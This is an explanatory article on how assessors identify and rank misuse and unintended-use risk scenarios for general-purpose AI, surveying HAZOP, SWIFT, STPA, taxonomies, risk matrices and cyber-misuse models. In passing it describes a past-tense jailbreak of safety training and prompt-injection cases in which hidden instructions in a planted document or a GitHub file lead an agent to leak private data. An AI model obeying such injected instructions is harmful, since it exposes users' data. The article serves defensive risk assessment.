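# Identifying Risk Scenarios for General-Purpose AI: Misuse and Unintended Use

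## Intended use, misuse and risk scenarios

Risk identification means finding and describing how a product or activity could cause harm. For general-purpose AI, meaning AI models and systems that can do many different tasks, it has to come before safety testing because someone must decide which bad outcomes to test for. A developer that tests whether a chatbot will help a novice grow a pathogen has already judged that outcome worth testing, and may have left out another that nobody on the team thought of. The assessors who make these choices work for developers, regulators, standards bodies and independent testing organisations. Most of their vocabulary comes from product safety and only partly fits AI.

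### The product-safety starting point

The usual reference is *Safety aspects* (2014), also known as Guide 51, in which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC advise people who write safety standards. The assessor first identifies a product's likely users, including vulnerable ones, and then its intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The next steps are to look for hazards that arise in those uses, estimate and evaluate the risk from each, and reduce any risk that is not tolerable. Because these later steps depend heavily on the description of use, the procedure has no obvious point at which to catch a hazard that arises only in a use nobody wrote down.

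Guide 51 defines intended use as "use in accordance with information provided with a product or system", or with common patterns of usage if the supplier provides no information. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the supplier did not intend but that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour", including the behaviour of children, elderly people and people with disabilities. A ladder maker therefore has to consider customers who stand on the top step, even if the label warns against it.

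The European Union's AI Act applies both ideas to software. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the Act's definitions, defines "intended purpose" as the use that the provider specifies in instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Misuse is reasonably foreseeable if it "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The reference to "other systems" goes beyond Guide 51 because it covers misuse by another AI system rather than a person.

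Neither definition settles whether foreseeable misuse includes crime. On a plain reading it does, because a fraudster's behaviour is predictable enough. *Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards* (2021), a guidance document from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, takes a narrower view. It limits reasonably foreseeable misuse to people who act in good faith and do not mean to break the law. Bad-faith use counts as "abuse", which manufacturers mostly need not consider when they develop a product, though the document makes an exception for some areas, such as security. For general-purpose AI that exception would have to be broad, because fraud, hacking and weapons development are among the main worries. The wider reading, which includes both careless and malicious use, therefore suits AI better.

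### Systems without a single purpose

Developers used to build one AI model for one problem, such as approving loans or detecting cancerous cells in images. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) point out in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* that the model and its use were then effectively the same thing, and nobody needed to govern them separately. This changed with foundation models, large models that others can adapt to many tasks. Suppose that a model has a fairly low rate of false summaries. That rate may not matter for summarizing a film review but may matter a lot for summarizing a legal contract. Piorkowski and colleagues conclude that which risks are relevant should depend on the use.

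This is good advice for a company that has settled on a use, but it helps the developer of the underlying model much less, because the model has no fixed list of uses. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "open-ended domains" for settings in which developers typically cannot anticipate and test every way people might use a system.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, reported that some providers were already excluding high-risk uses in their acceptable-use policies to reduce their exposure to regulation. A version of the article in CEE Legal Matters gives a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids the use of its Copilot assistant for filtering job applications, but an employee uses it to screen CVs anyway. The employer might then legally become the provider of a high-risk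 system without realising it. A clause forbidding a use can shift legal responsibility, but it does not make the assistant any less able to screen CVs. It is also fairly good evidence that the provider foresaw the forbidden use.

What an AI model can do also depends on how people prompt it, which tools they connect to it and how they later modify it. Bengio and colleagues describe research in which users got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that a model may be tested with less computing power, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will give it. Even modifications that look harmless can make a model less reliable. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of language models that researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further, to sound warm or empathetic.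 These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models, so standard tests would not have revealed the problem.

Ziosi and colleagues call the frameworks for anticipating misuse immature, and they find that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. They class this as a shortcoming of implementation, because people broadly agree that assessors should look beyond intended use but few have a working routine for doing so. This may slightly understate the problem, since even assessors who listed every use could not yet reliably predict what the model will be able to do in each one.

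### Misuse, careless use and malfunction

Harm from an AI system can arise when someone uses it maliciously, when a user who means no harm is careless or does something the developer never expected, or when the system fails during its intended use. Misuse and unintended use cover the first two cases. They exclude malfunctions during intended use, such as a translation tool mistranslating a menu, but include malfunctions that are part of an unintended use.

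Some published classifications divide risks differently. Bengio and colleagues sort them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, meaning those that result from the widespread deployment of AI across society. They have no separate category for careless use. They list misleading advice under malfunctions, and they list loneliness among users of companion apps under systemic risks, along with automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny. An assessor who used the three categories as a checklist would have to look under both malfunctions and systemic risks to find the risks involving ordinary users.

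Intended use, unintended use and misuse are hard to tell apart in practice. A request rarely reveals the intention behind it, since a novelist and a burglar can ask the same question about locks. The classification also depends on the developer's own documents, so companionship is an unintended use of one chatbot and the advertised purpose of another. CEN and CENELEC add a category of "other expected use" for uses that the manufacturer's information does not describe but that nobody could fairly call misuse. This may well be the largest category for a general chatbot.

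### The parts of a risk scenario

A risk scenario is a described path from a system and its user, through a series of events, to a stated harm. The terms for its parts come from ISO 31073, an international vocabulary that the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces:

- A **risk source** is anything that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination. In AI it may be an ability of the model, a tool it can reach or a habit of its users.
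- An **event** is an occurrence or a change of circumstances. It can also be something that people expected and that fails to happen, such as a warning that never appears.
- A **consequence** is an outcome of the event that affects someone's objectives. In safety work the consequence of interest is harm.
- **Probability** is the chance of an occurrence, as a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain).

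In the ISO vocabulary, **magnitude** describes the level of a risk, which combines consequences and likelihood. Assessors of AI scenarios more often use the word to mean only the size of the harm if it occurs, which Guide 51 calls severity. Using this narrower sense avoids counting likelihood twice.

"Risk" has two standard meanings. ISO 31073 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can be good or bad. Guide 51 and the AI Act define it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Ziosi and colleagues prefer Guide 51's definition for advanced AI, because the aim there is to protect people. But Guide 51 defines harm narrowly, as injury or damage to health, property or the environment. OPSS, the British product safety regulator, also counts mental, social and economic harm. Someone assessing a chatbot needs the broader list, because a person who loses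 their savings to a scam may have suffered no injury or property damage.

The idea of building risk out of scenarios goes back to Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. To ask about a risk, on their account, is to ask what can happen, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. The answer takes the form of a list of triplets:

R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

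Here sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ its consequence. Unlike a single risk score, this notation makes clear that a scenario missing from the list adds nothing to the total, however severe its consequence. Kaplan and Garrick extended their definition to deal with completeness as well as uncertainty. Each probability and consequence also belongs to a particular scenario. OPSS likewise judges severity under the conditions the scenario describes, so a vague scenario cannot have a precise severity.

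Practitioners use sentence templates to keep scenarios specific. The New Zealand government's template, in Digital.govt.nz's *Describe the risk scenarios*, states a cause, the event it leads to and the resulting impact. ISACA's *How to Write Strong Risk Scenarios and Statements* describes the OpenFAIR standard's format, which names a threat actor, the asset under attack, the effect on it and, optionally, the method. The OpenFAIR format works well for hacking but has no natural place for a user harmed by their own ordinary use of a product.

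Writing scenarios is one stage in a longer sequence, which Ziosi and colleagues divide into five:

1. **Planning** sets the scope, including intended and unintended uses, and the criteria for how much risk is acceptable.
2. **Identification** finds the risk sources, events and consequences, often with hazard analysis techniques such as structured brainstorming.
3. **Analysis** estimates how likely and how severe the consequences are.
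4. **Evaluation** compares those estimates with the criteria.
5. **Mitigation** reduces the risk until it is acceptable.

The stages overlap, and assessors repeat them. The order still matters because when planners leave a use out of the scope, assessors tend not to develop a scenario for it, and without a scenario, no one estimates the risk or designs a safeguard.

### Three scenarios for one chatbot

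A hypothetical developer advertises a general chatbot as a helper for writing, research and everyday questions. The terms of use forbid fraud, restrict the service to adults and warn users not to rely on it for legal advice. An assessor might write the following three scenarios, among many others.

| Scenario | Actor | Risk source | Path | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster | A criminal with a stolen list of bank customers | Fluent, personalised writing at almost no cost | The criminal asks for polite account notices in small, innocent-looking steps, then sends them out. Some customers reply and transfer money. | Customers lose savings and suffer distress. |
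| Lonely teenager | A 15-year-old who gave a false age | A warm tone and constant availability | The teenager talks to the chatbot every night and sees friends less. When the teenager mentions despair, the chatbot sympathises but never suggests outside help. | Isolation deepens, and a treatable depression goes untreated. |
| Office worker | A manager at a small firm with no lawyer | Confident false statements, and the manager's trust in them | The manager asks how much notice an employee must get. The chatbot gives the wrong period, and the manager dismisses the employee on that basis. | The employee loses pay, and the firm faces a legal claim. |

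The fraudster's case is clearly misuse. The teenager's use is unintended but not malicious. The office worker's case is borderline because the chatbot malfunctions in a use that the terms warn against but that the advertisement's mention of "everyday questions" more or less invites.

Deciding which scenarios belong on a list like this one is separate from judging how likely each one is. An engineer who followed the CEN and CENELEC guidance, and did not count the chatbot as a security matter, could leave out the fraudster as a case of abuse. A security analyst who used the OpenFAIR format might leave out the teenager because that scenario has no attacker. A quality team could classify the office worker's scenario as an accuracy bug. All three could do this without considering how likely the missing harm was. The list also depends on how narrowly the assessor defines each scenario. "Fraudster"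 could be split into fake bank notices, romance scams and false invoices. Each would be less probable than fraud in general, but the total risk would be the same.

The assessor also judges how likely and how bad each scenario is. Guide 51 breaks the probability of harm into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the office worker, the assessor would ask how many managers put legal questions to the chatbot, how often it answers wrongly and they act on the answer, and how often someone catches the mistake before the dismissal takes effect. The answers would come from usage records, accuracy tests and perhaps a survey of small firms.

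Scale also matters, because a harm that is rare per conversation can still occur often across all conversations. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot holds ten million conversations a day and one in a million ends in serious harm. The expected frequency is then ten cases a day, or 3,650 a year. If an assessor reports only that the harm is "very unlikely", readers can't tell whether this refers to the probability per conversation or the expected frequency.

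People ran bank scams long before chatbots existed, so in the fraudster's case the assessor has to say whether the estimate covers all fraud involving the chatbot or only the fraud that would not have happened without it. The second figure requires a baseline, a level of risk to compare against, and developers do not share one. Ziosi and colleagues found them using human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models. If an older chatbot could already write the same notices, the new one adds little fraud compared with the older one, but perhaps a good deal compared with a world without chatbots. Evidence is thin for either comparison. Bengio and colleagues find that the use of AI in scams is well documented, but systematic data on how common and how severe the harm is remain limited. Companion apps have tens of millions of users, and the same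 report finds signs that a small minority of them become lonelier and withdraw from other people. Lonely people may be more likely to seek out these apps, so those signs alone do not show how much of the effect the apps cause.

The two judgements can also be hard to separate. Suppose two psychologists rate the teenager scenario and one gives a far higher magnitude than the other. They may disagree about what chatbots do to adolescents, or one may have pictured a 13-year-old in crisis and the other a bored 17-year-old. In the second case they have rated different scenarios, and adding an exact age and history to the description would narrow the gap more than another round of scoring.

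## Methods for working out what could go wrong

A few colleagues would probably think of the fraudster, the lonely teenager and the office worker without any special method. Engineers in hazardous industries such as chemicals and aviation use structured methods to find the scenarios that such a group would miss. AI developers seem to have been slow to adopt these methods. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that the leading companies' safety frameworks mention expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but describe no structured way to identify hazards.

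Some methods start with how the product should work, and others with a harm, a list of known risks or a type of attacker. Anything people leave out at the start tends to be missing from the finished analysis.

### Guided brainstorming

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, dates from the 1970s and is common in the process industries. A team divides the system into nodes, each with its own function, such as a pipe that carries coolant to a reactor. It lists each node's attributes, such as flow and temperature, and combines them with a fixed set of guide words. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) gives the most common ones as "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of" and "other than". Combining "no" with "flow" gives the deviation "no flow", and the team asks what could cause it and what would follow.

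HAZOP assumes that a problem can arise only through a deviation from the intended design. This works for a coolant pipe, which has a correct flow rate. A general-purpose assistant has no single intended use to deviate from, so the team has to supply an intention for each use it examines. Suppose that the hypothetical developer of the writing and research chatbot runs a HAZOP on one node, "the chatbot gives a user personal advice". Part of the worksheet might look like this:

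| Guide word and attribute | Deviation | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| No + referral | The chatbot never mentions a doctor, a helpline or a relative. | A user in despair gets no outside help. |
| More + time | The user talks to the chatbot for four hours every night. | The user withdraws from friends. |
| Less + doubt | The reply sounds more certain than it should. | A manager dismisses an employee with too little notice. |
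| As well as + advice | The chatbot also praises the user's plan. | The user puts their savings into a bad business. |
| Part of + facts | The user mentions only one of two medicines they take. | The chatbot recommends a dangerous combination. |
| Other than + reader | Someone other than the user reads the conversation. | An abusive partner learns of a plan to leave. |

Using the worksheet, the team again identifies the teenager and the office worker, along with an abusive partner it might otherwise have missed. It does not identify the fraudster, because when someone asks for a polite account notice and the chatbot writes a good one, there is no deviation at this node. To find the fraud, the team would need another node for what happens to a text after it leaves the chatbot. The "no referral" row also depends on the team having already decided that a chatbot should refer people to outside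 help. A team that thought of the product as a writing tool would not have listed referral as an attribute.

The number of combinations makes this method difficult in practice. Six guide words, ten attributes and twenty nodes give 1,200 deviations for a single use of the chatbot. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns of this combinatorial explosion and of questionable results when the study's boundary is too vast or poorly defined. For a general-purpose assistant, the boundary is both too vast and poorly defined.

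The Structured What-If Technique (SWIFT) is a lighter method, which the UK Ministry of Defence describes as an efficient alternative to HAZOP that examines whole systems or subsystems instead of individual items. The blog post *Structured What-If Technique as a Risk Assessment Tool* explains that a facilitator works through broad guidewords, such as timing and amount, and participants respond with questions that often begin "what if?" or "how could?" For the chatbot, someone might ask "What if the user is a child?" or "How could an honest, accurate answer help someone to hurt another person?" The second question would lead the group to the fraudster almost at once. SWIFT therefore probably suits general-purpose AI better, but it doesn't require the group to examine every node, as HAZOP does, so a tired group can skip a whole part of the system without noticing.

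Evidence on how much these workshops find comes mostly from other fields. *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk‐assessment methods for patient safety*, a review of work in surgery, includes a SWIFT exercise that identified 102 risks. The top 20 recommendations covered about 75% of the total estimated risk, but that total included only the processes the group had considered. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) set a harder test at a clinic for patients on blood-thinning drugs, comparing SWIFT with a second technique and both with risks that retrospective methods had identified. A developer could run a similar test on a chatbot only if someone had kept a good record of the harms it had already caused.

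### Working back from a harm

Fishbone analysis starts with an unwanted event and looks for its causes. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews ten techniques from other industries and recommends this one to AI developers as simple and quick. The team writes the event at the head of a fish-shaped diagram and draws the main categories of cause as bones. Common categories are equipment, people, environment, methods, management and money. For each bone, the team keeps asking "why?" or "how might that occur?" until the answers stop being useful. In an aviation example, a tyre fails because the tyres did not match, and they did not match because someone had replaced one with a newer version.

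For the teenager, the event at the head of the diagram could be "a depressed 15-year-old gets no treatment". The team might write under equipment that the chatbot sympathises but never suggests outside help, and under methods that the sign-up form accepts any date of birth. They might add under management that the company judges the product by how long people talk to it, and under environment that the local counsellor has a six-month waiting list. The team could intervene in several of these places, some of which have nothing to do with the AI model.

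Koessler and Schuett think that a fishbone diagram is less likely to miss causes than plain brainstorming, but they note that a team that forgets a category will miss the causes in it. The diagram also does not show feedback. A teenager who sees friends less may feel lonelier, talk to the chatbot more and then see friends even less. On a fishbone these would appear as separate causes, with nothing to show that they reinforce each other. Somebody has to supply the harm at the head of the diagram, because the method can explain how a known harm might happen but has no step for discovering one that nobody has mentioned.

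### Systems-theoretic process analysis

Systems-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, treats safety as a matter of control. Accidents can happen even when every component works as designed, because the components, the people and the organisation interact badly. The method has four stages:

1. Define the system, the losses that its stakeholders want to avoid and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
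2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each process and what feedback they get.
3. For each control action, ask whether it could be unsafe if nobody takes it, if somebody does take it, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon.
4. Work out why each unsafe action might occur.

One of the control actions available to the chatbot's developer is to suspend an account it suspects of fraud. The developer might never suspend the fraudster, or it might suspend a bank employee who writes genuine notices. It might act only after the fraudster has sent 50,000 messages, or restore the account before anyone has investigated. When the team asks why the suspension came late, it may find that the monitoring software checks each request separately and each one looks innocent, alapse that the HAZOP analysis of the advice node did not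 reveal.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts the early steps of STPA to an AI agent, meaning a model that uses software tools to act on its own. The agent in the paper resolves calendar conflicts and can list events, change them and send email. The analysts first identify the people the agent affects and what each of them values, then turn each value into a possible loss. For example, a user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. In the paper's example, a user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease conflicts with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the colleagues, and the email discloses the appointment even though every tool has worked correctly.

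Doshi and colleagues turned the resulting requirements into formal rules, then used software to search a model of the system for violations. The software quickly found leaks without the rules, but found none within the range it searched when the rules were in place. This is much stronger than a claim that the agent will usually behave safely, though it applies only to the losses the analysts had listed. Doshi and colleagues deliberately chose a narrow agent because the wide scope of a general-purpose agent makes precise safety requirements hard to write.

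The first stage is also difficult when people disagree about what counts as a loss. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) points out that engineers have traditionally used STPA where people agree about what is unsafe. Everyone agrees that a plane crash is a loss, but people disagree about whether a teenager who spends every evening with a friendly chatbot has lost anything, and the analysis cannot settle that.

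How much STPA adds to other methods is unclear. Mylius cites a Google pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects that would probably have led to fewer major incidents, by at least four, if they had been found earlier. The result is impressive, but the pilot concerned service reliability, and the judgement about prevented incidents was made in hindsight. STPA's inventors claim that it finds more causes than other techniques, but Koessler and Schuett report that this is contested and that it may find different causes rather than more. Either would be a good reason to use it alongside another method, and Mylius suggests using it to check the coverage of existing safety work.

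### Taxonomies and repositories

A risk taxonomy sorts risks into categories, like the three in the International AI Safety Report. According to Koessler and Schuett, an organisation usually builds one by collecting the risks it already knows about, arranging them and trying to fill the gaps. Ideally, the categories do not overlap and together cover all relevant risks.

Sorting risks into categories can reveal new ones. Koessler and Schuett discuss a 2018 classification by Avin and colleagues, which sorts global catastrophes by the critical system affected, how the harm spreads and why prevention fails. The only AI risk it mentions is weaponisation. By combining its categories differently, Koessler and Schuett arrive at another scenario, in which food supply chains come to rely entirely on AI systems and then break down because people trust those systems too much.

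They also warn that a fully comprehensive taxonomy is rarely possible and that any one taxonomy will most likely miss some risks. They therefore advise AI companies to keep at least two complementary typologies of catastrophic risk and to review them regularly, for example every three or six months. They also caution that any risk assessment technique can create a false sense of security when its users lack training or knowledge of the subject. Taxonomies seem especially prone to this, because a table with no empty cells looks finished even if its columns are wrong, and a category called "other" makes any list formally complete without identifying any additional risks.

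Repositories gather risks from many sources into one catalogue. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the MIT AI Risk Repository as a catalogue of a large number of diverse risks, both potential and observed, with many overlapping entries. Because of the overlap, the number of entries is a poor measure of coverage. For example, ten entries on fraud may help an assessor less than one on domestic abuse. Someone also has to turn a short entry such as "loss of privacy" into a full scenario before anyone can assess it.

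A repository is probably most useful for catching risks that an assessor has overlooked. After a SWIFT workshop, the assessor can go through the repository and ask why any type of risk is missing from the workshop's list. But a repository cannot contain a harm that nobody has described, and incident databases are narrower because they record only what has already gone wrong. Checklists have the same weakness. Koessler and Schuett suggest adding open-ended questions to them, although these require more expertise from whoever fills in the form.

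### Tracing paths forward and backward

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework based on probabilistic risk assessment, which the nuclear and aerospace industries use to estimate the chance of accidents from chains of events. The researchers accept that nobody can list every way AI might cause harm, so they try to sample the possibilities systematically.

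The framework groups hazards under four headings. Capabilities are what the system can do, such as plan or persuade. Domain knowledge covers subjects such as chemistry or human psychology. Affordances are the inputs, tools and surroundings that let the system act, such as internet access. Impact domains are the areas where harm occurs, including individuals, society and the biosphere. Each heading is divided over several levels into single hazards. The lowest-level entries are only examples, and assessors have to add the hazards that apply to their own system.

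Assessors then examine the entries in three ways. In bottleneck analysis, they imagine that one item has reached its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same. Suppose the chatbot's writing doesn't improve, but it can now send email and read the replies. The fraudster no longer has to paste each notice into a message and can leave the chatbot to run thousands of conversations. Assessors would miss this risk if they considered only how much the writing might improve.

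In competence-incompetence analysis, analysts ask what could happen if the system does something harmful well, as with the fraud notice, or something useful badly, as with the wrong notice period. This covers the fraudster, whom the HAZOP worksheet missed because the chatbot had performed well. Wisakanto and colleagues expect hazards of competence to cause the larger harms. They also consider these hazards harder to test for, because a system can succeed in harmful ways that nobody specified in advance.

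The third exercise is to examine pairs of items that may be more dangerous together than separately. Groups of three or more are too numerous to examine them all, so for those the framework uses threats that people have already catalogued or imagined.

The assessors next work out how hazards could lead to harm. Working forward, they start from a feature of the system and ask what it could lead to. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system can add outside documents to the collection it searches for answers. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions. When someone later asks a routine question, the system retrieves the document, follows the instructions and forwards sensitive data to an outsider. Working backward, the assessors start from a harm such as mass manipulation and ask what it would require. According to the paper, mass manipulation would require advanced psychological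 modelling, which needs sophisticated reasoning and knowledge of human behaviour. If the assessors identify a capability this way that they missed when working forward, they have found a gap in their analysis.

This is the broadest of the methods, but its breadth limits the quality of its answers. Wisakanto and colleagues say they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Many steps also depend on judgement, such as deciding what the "highest plausible level" of a capability is and which hazards to write in at the bottom of the index, so two careful teams could follow all the instructions and still produce rather different lists.

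### From many cyberattacks to nine scenarios

For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) wanted a small number of scenarios that they could model in detail, with estimates of how many attackers there are, how often they try, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. They built each scenario from an actor, a target and a vector, meaning the sequence of events by which the actor causes harm.

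The researchers classified actors using an existing scale of operational capacity, which runs from OC1 (amateur attempts by hobbyists) to OC5 (the top operations of the most capable states). They took targets from American and British lists of critical sectors, which they sorted into four groups. They based vectors on attack types from a study of attempted AI use in real cyberattacks, then reworked these with cybersecurity experts because an item such as phishing is only one step in an attack.

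Five actor levels and four target groups make 20 pairs. Combining these with just six of the attack types that the report names would give 120 candidates. Murray and colleagues narrowed the field with four principles. They favoured scenarios that had been common in the past, removed unrealistic ones, kept only those in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, and dropped near-duplicates. Nine remained:

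| Actor | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Financially attractive, data-rich organisations | Social engineering and fraudulent business email |
| OC2 | The same | Data theft and extortion with purchased passwords |
| OC2 | The same | Phishing and software that steals login details |
| OC3 | The same | Flooding a service with traffic until it fails |
| OC3 | Small companies in that group | Ransomware |
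| OC3 | Large companies in that group | Ransomware |
| OC4 | Small infrastructure facilities | Sabotage and disruption |
| OC4 | Large infrastructure facilities | Sabotage and disruption |
| OC5 | Government, defence and communications | Espionage with malware that changes its form |

Four cybersecurity experts helped develop and refine this list over several rounds. The method section does not identify who applied each filter, but all four filters require expert judgement. To apply historical prevalence, for example, someone has to choose which records to trust and decide how many incidents count as common, and attacks that victims conceal will look rare.

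The realism filter excluded, for example, hobby hackers who attack critical infrastructure, because they generally cannot do this. That judgement is sensible for hackers without AI, but a study of AI misuse might hope to find out whether AI changes it. Murray and colleagues partly address this by pairing small and large targets to see whether AI lets attackers take on better-defended victims. However, the attacker's level stays the same within each pair, so the list cannot be used to test whether an amateur could do an expert's work.

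Expected uplift, the added risk due to AI, is perhaps the most awkward filter, because the team has to guess the quantity that its models are later meant to estimate. When the team ran its models, the AI systems of the time added risk in seven of the nine scenarios, so readers can see that the other two were less affected than the filter might suggest. Nobody estimated the uplift for the discarded scenarios, so readers cannot see whether the filter wrongly excluded any.

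Whether two scenarios count as duplicates depends on which differences matter. The team kept ransomware against small and large companies as two scenarios because it wanted to compare them. Another team might have merged them and used the free place for a scenario about transport and emergency services, which form one of the four target groups but appear in none of the nine scenarios.

Two attacks on AI agents offer a rough test of whether favouring historical prevalence keeps out new kinds of harm. One is the planted document that Wisakanto and colleagues describe. The other is a case on the code-sharing site GitHub, cited by Doshi and colleagues, in which hidden instructions led an agent to read private files and publish them. Both would do badly on historical prevalence, because agents with this kind of access are recent. Murray and colleagues treat prevalence as a preference, not a strict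 rule, so a strong candidate might still have passed. But both attacks might well have been missed before the filter was applied, because none of the attack types the report names is specific to AI agents, and all nine scenarios describe familiar crimes that AI could make easier.

The prevalence filter does seem to exclude some new harms, but the team's starting lists probably exclude more. For simplicity, the team also counted only economic damage, which leaves out harms such as an abusive partner reading someone's conversations.

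Without past data, it is hard to estimate how much damage an attack does when no AI is involved, and so hard to say what AI adds. Favouring attacks with a history is therefore reasonable in a study of how AI changes existing cybercrime, but it is a poor way to search for new dangers. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that waiting for empirical evidence creates a systematic blind spot. Assessors who need to do both could reserve a few places for scenarios with no precedent and accept rougher estimates for them.

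### What a selected set leaves out

Jackson and colleagues based their paper on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Wisakanto and Murray, who build these methods, are among the authors who question their coverage. Any detailed model has to concentrate on a small subset of scenarios, and if these cover only a fraction of the possibilities, the model may systematically understate the total risk. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds on risk.

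Kaplan and Garrick's notation, with pᵢ for probability and xᵢ for consequence, makes the reasoning easy to follow. The expected harm from a selected set S cannot exceed the expected harm from all scenarios:

Σ pᵢxᵢ (for i in S) ≤ Σ pᵢxᵢ (for all i)

If the estimates are right and the scenarios do not overlap, the expected harm from the scenarios in S is a lower bound on the total, because scenarios outside S can only add harm. For example, if the scenarios in S came to an expected $10 billion a year, the true total would be at least that much. But a team that overestimates one probability, or counts the same stolen money under both phishing and data theft, could end up with a figure above the true total.

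A lower bound on risk can still show that the risk is already too high, and Jackson and colleagues consider it valuable for finding the main paths to harm and comparing safeguards. It is much less suitable for showing that a system is safe enough to release, because a developer then needs some idea of how high the risk could be, including from scenarios that nobody modelled.

Jackson and colleagues find no objective criteria for deciding when a set of scenarios is "sufficient". Even in cybersecurity, which has established taxonomies and a long record of attacks, scenario lists cover only some of the risks. Coverage is harder to judge for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, because those have no historical analogues.

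Assessors can at least look for signs that a list of risk scenarios is too short. If two teams work separately and their lists barely overlap, both have probably missed many scenarios. Close agreement is weaker evidence that the lists are complete, because both teams may have trained in the same field and consulted the same repository.

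## Models that combine probability and magnitude

After listing scenarios, assessors have to combine the probability and magnitude of each to decide which matter most. Some assessors sort scenarios into categories, and others estimate both as numbers and multiply them. Sorting is quicker, but it can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a table with categories of likelihood on one side and categories of consequence on the other. Each cell has a preset rating, usually a colour. A chatbot developer might put a user who commits fraud under "frequent" and "serious", and a user who gets help with a pathogen under "rare" and "catastrophic". If both cells are orange, the matrix gives the developer no reason to spend more on preventing one than the other.

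Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. One cause is range compression, where very different risks get the same rating. If "rare" means anything below 1% a year, annual chances of 1 in 200 and 1 in 2 million are both "rare".

Matrices can also rank risks in the wrong order, especially when more severe hazards are less frequent. Suppose severity and frequency both run from 0 to 1, the matrix divides each into low and high at 0.5, and frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with severity 0.3 then has frequency 0.45, and their product is 0.135. The matrix rates it "low" because both values are low. A hazard with severity 0.6 has frequency 0.15 and a product of only 0.09, but the matrix rates it "medium" because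 its severity is high. An assessor who followed these ratings would deal with the smaller risk first. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases because they can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) point out that this pattern is common, since safety work tends to make the most serious hazards rarer. They tested Cox's criticism on Canadian data for 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. Severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), and the "low" category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. But the real data did not produce the ranking error, which appeared only when they generated extra data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. They conclude that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them.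 This seems about right, because a matrix can help a group set aside the obviously minor risks but is a poor way to choose between two that both look bad.

Vatanpour and colleagues also quote an ISO standard's warning that users of a matrix cannot add risks together, so no number of "low" risks makes a "medium" one. This is a problem when assessing a general-purpose chatbot, which may cause many kinds of small harm to a great many people.

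Defining the categories numerically removes some of the ambiguity. Wisakanto and colleagues' adaptation of probabilistic risk assessment keeps a matrix but defines its likelihood levels as bands of odds, so two assessors can at least agree on what "unlikely" means. Range compression remains because the bands are wide.

### Multiplying four factors

For deliberate misuse, assessors can estimate the harm directly:

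expected annual harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × harm per success

The following figures are invented. They describe one type of online theft, first without AI and then with it.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 100 | 120 | × 1.2 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 10 | 15 | × 1.5 |
| Probability of success | 0.05 | 0.07 | × 1.4 |
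| Harm per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | × 1.1 |
| **Expected annual harm** | **$10 million** | **about $27.7 million** | **× 2.8** |

Without AI, the thieves make 1,000 attempts a year and succeed 50 times. With AI, they make 1,800 attempts and succeed 126 times, and each theft costs the victim a little more. No factor doubles, but the expected harm nearly triples. A developer that tested only whether its AI model made each attempt more likely to succeed would find the 1.4-fold increase but miss the increases in attempts and in the loss per theft. Errors in the estimates multiply in the same way, so experts who differ modestly on each factor can reach very different totals.

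An assessor can also work out how much each factor contributed. Murray and colleagues used Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a total fairly among its causes, in their study of nine cyberattack scenarios. When a model only multiplies its factors, each factor's share depends on the logarithm of its own increase. In the invented example, the extra attempts account for about 40% of the rise, the higher success rate for 33%, the new actors for 18% and the larger losses for 9%. A defender might conclude that slowing thieves down would help more than limiting what they can take.

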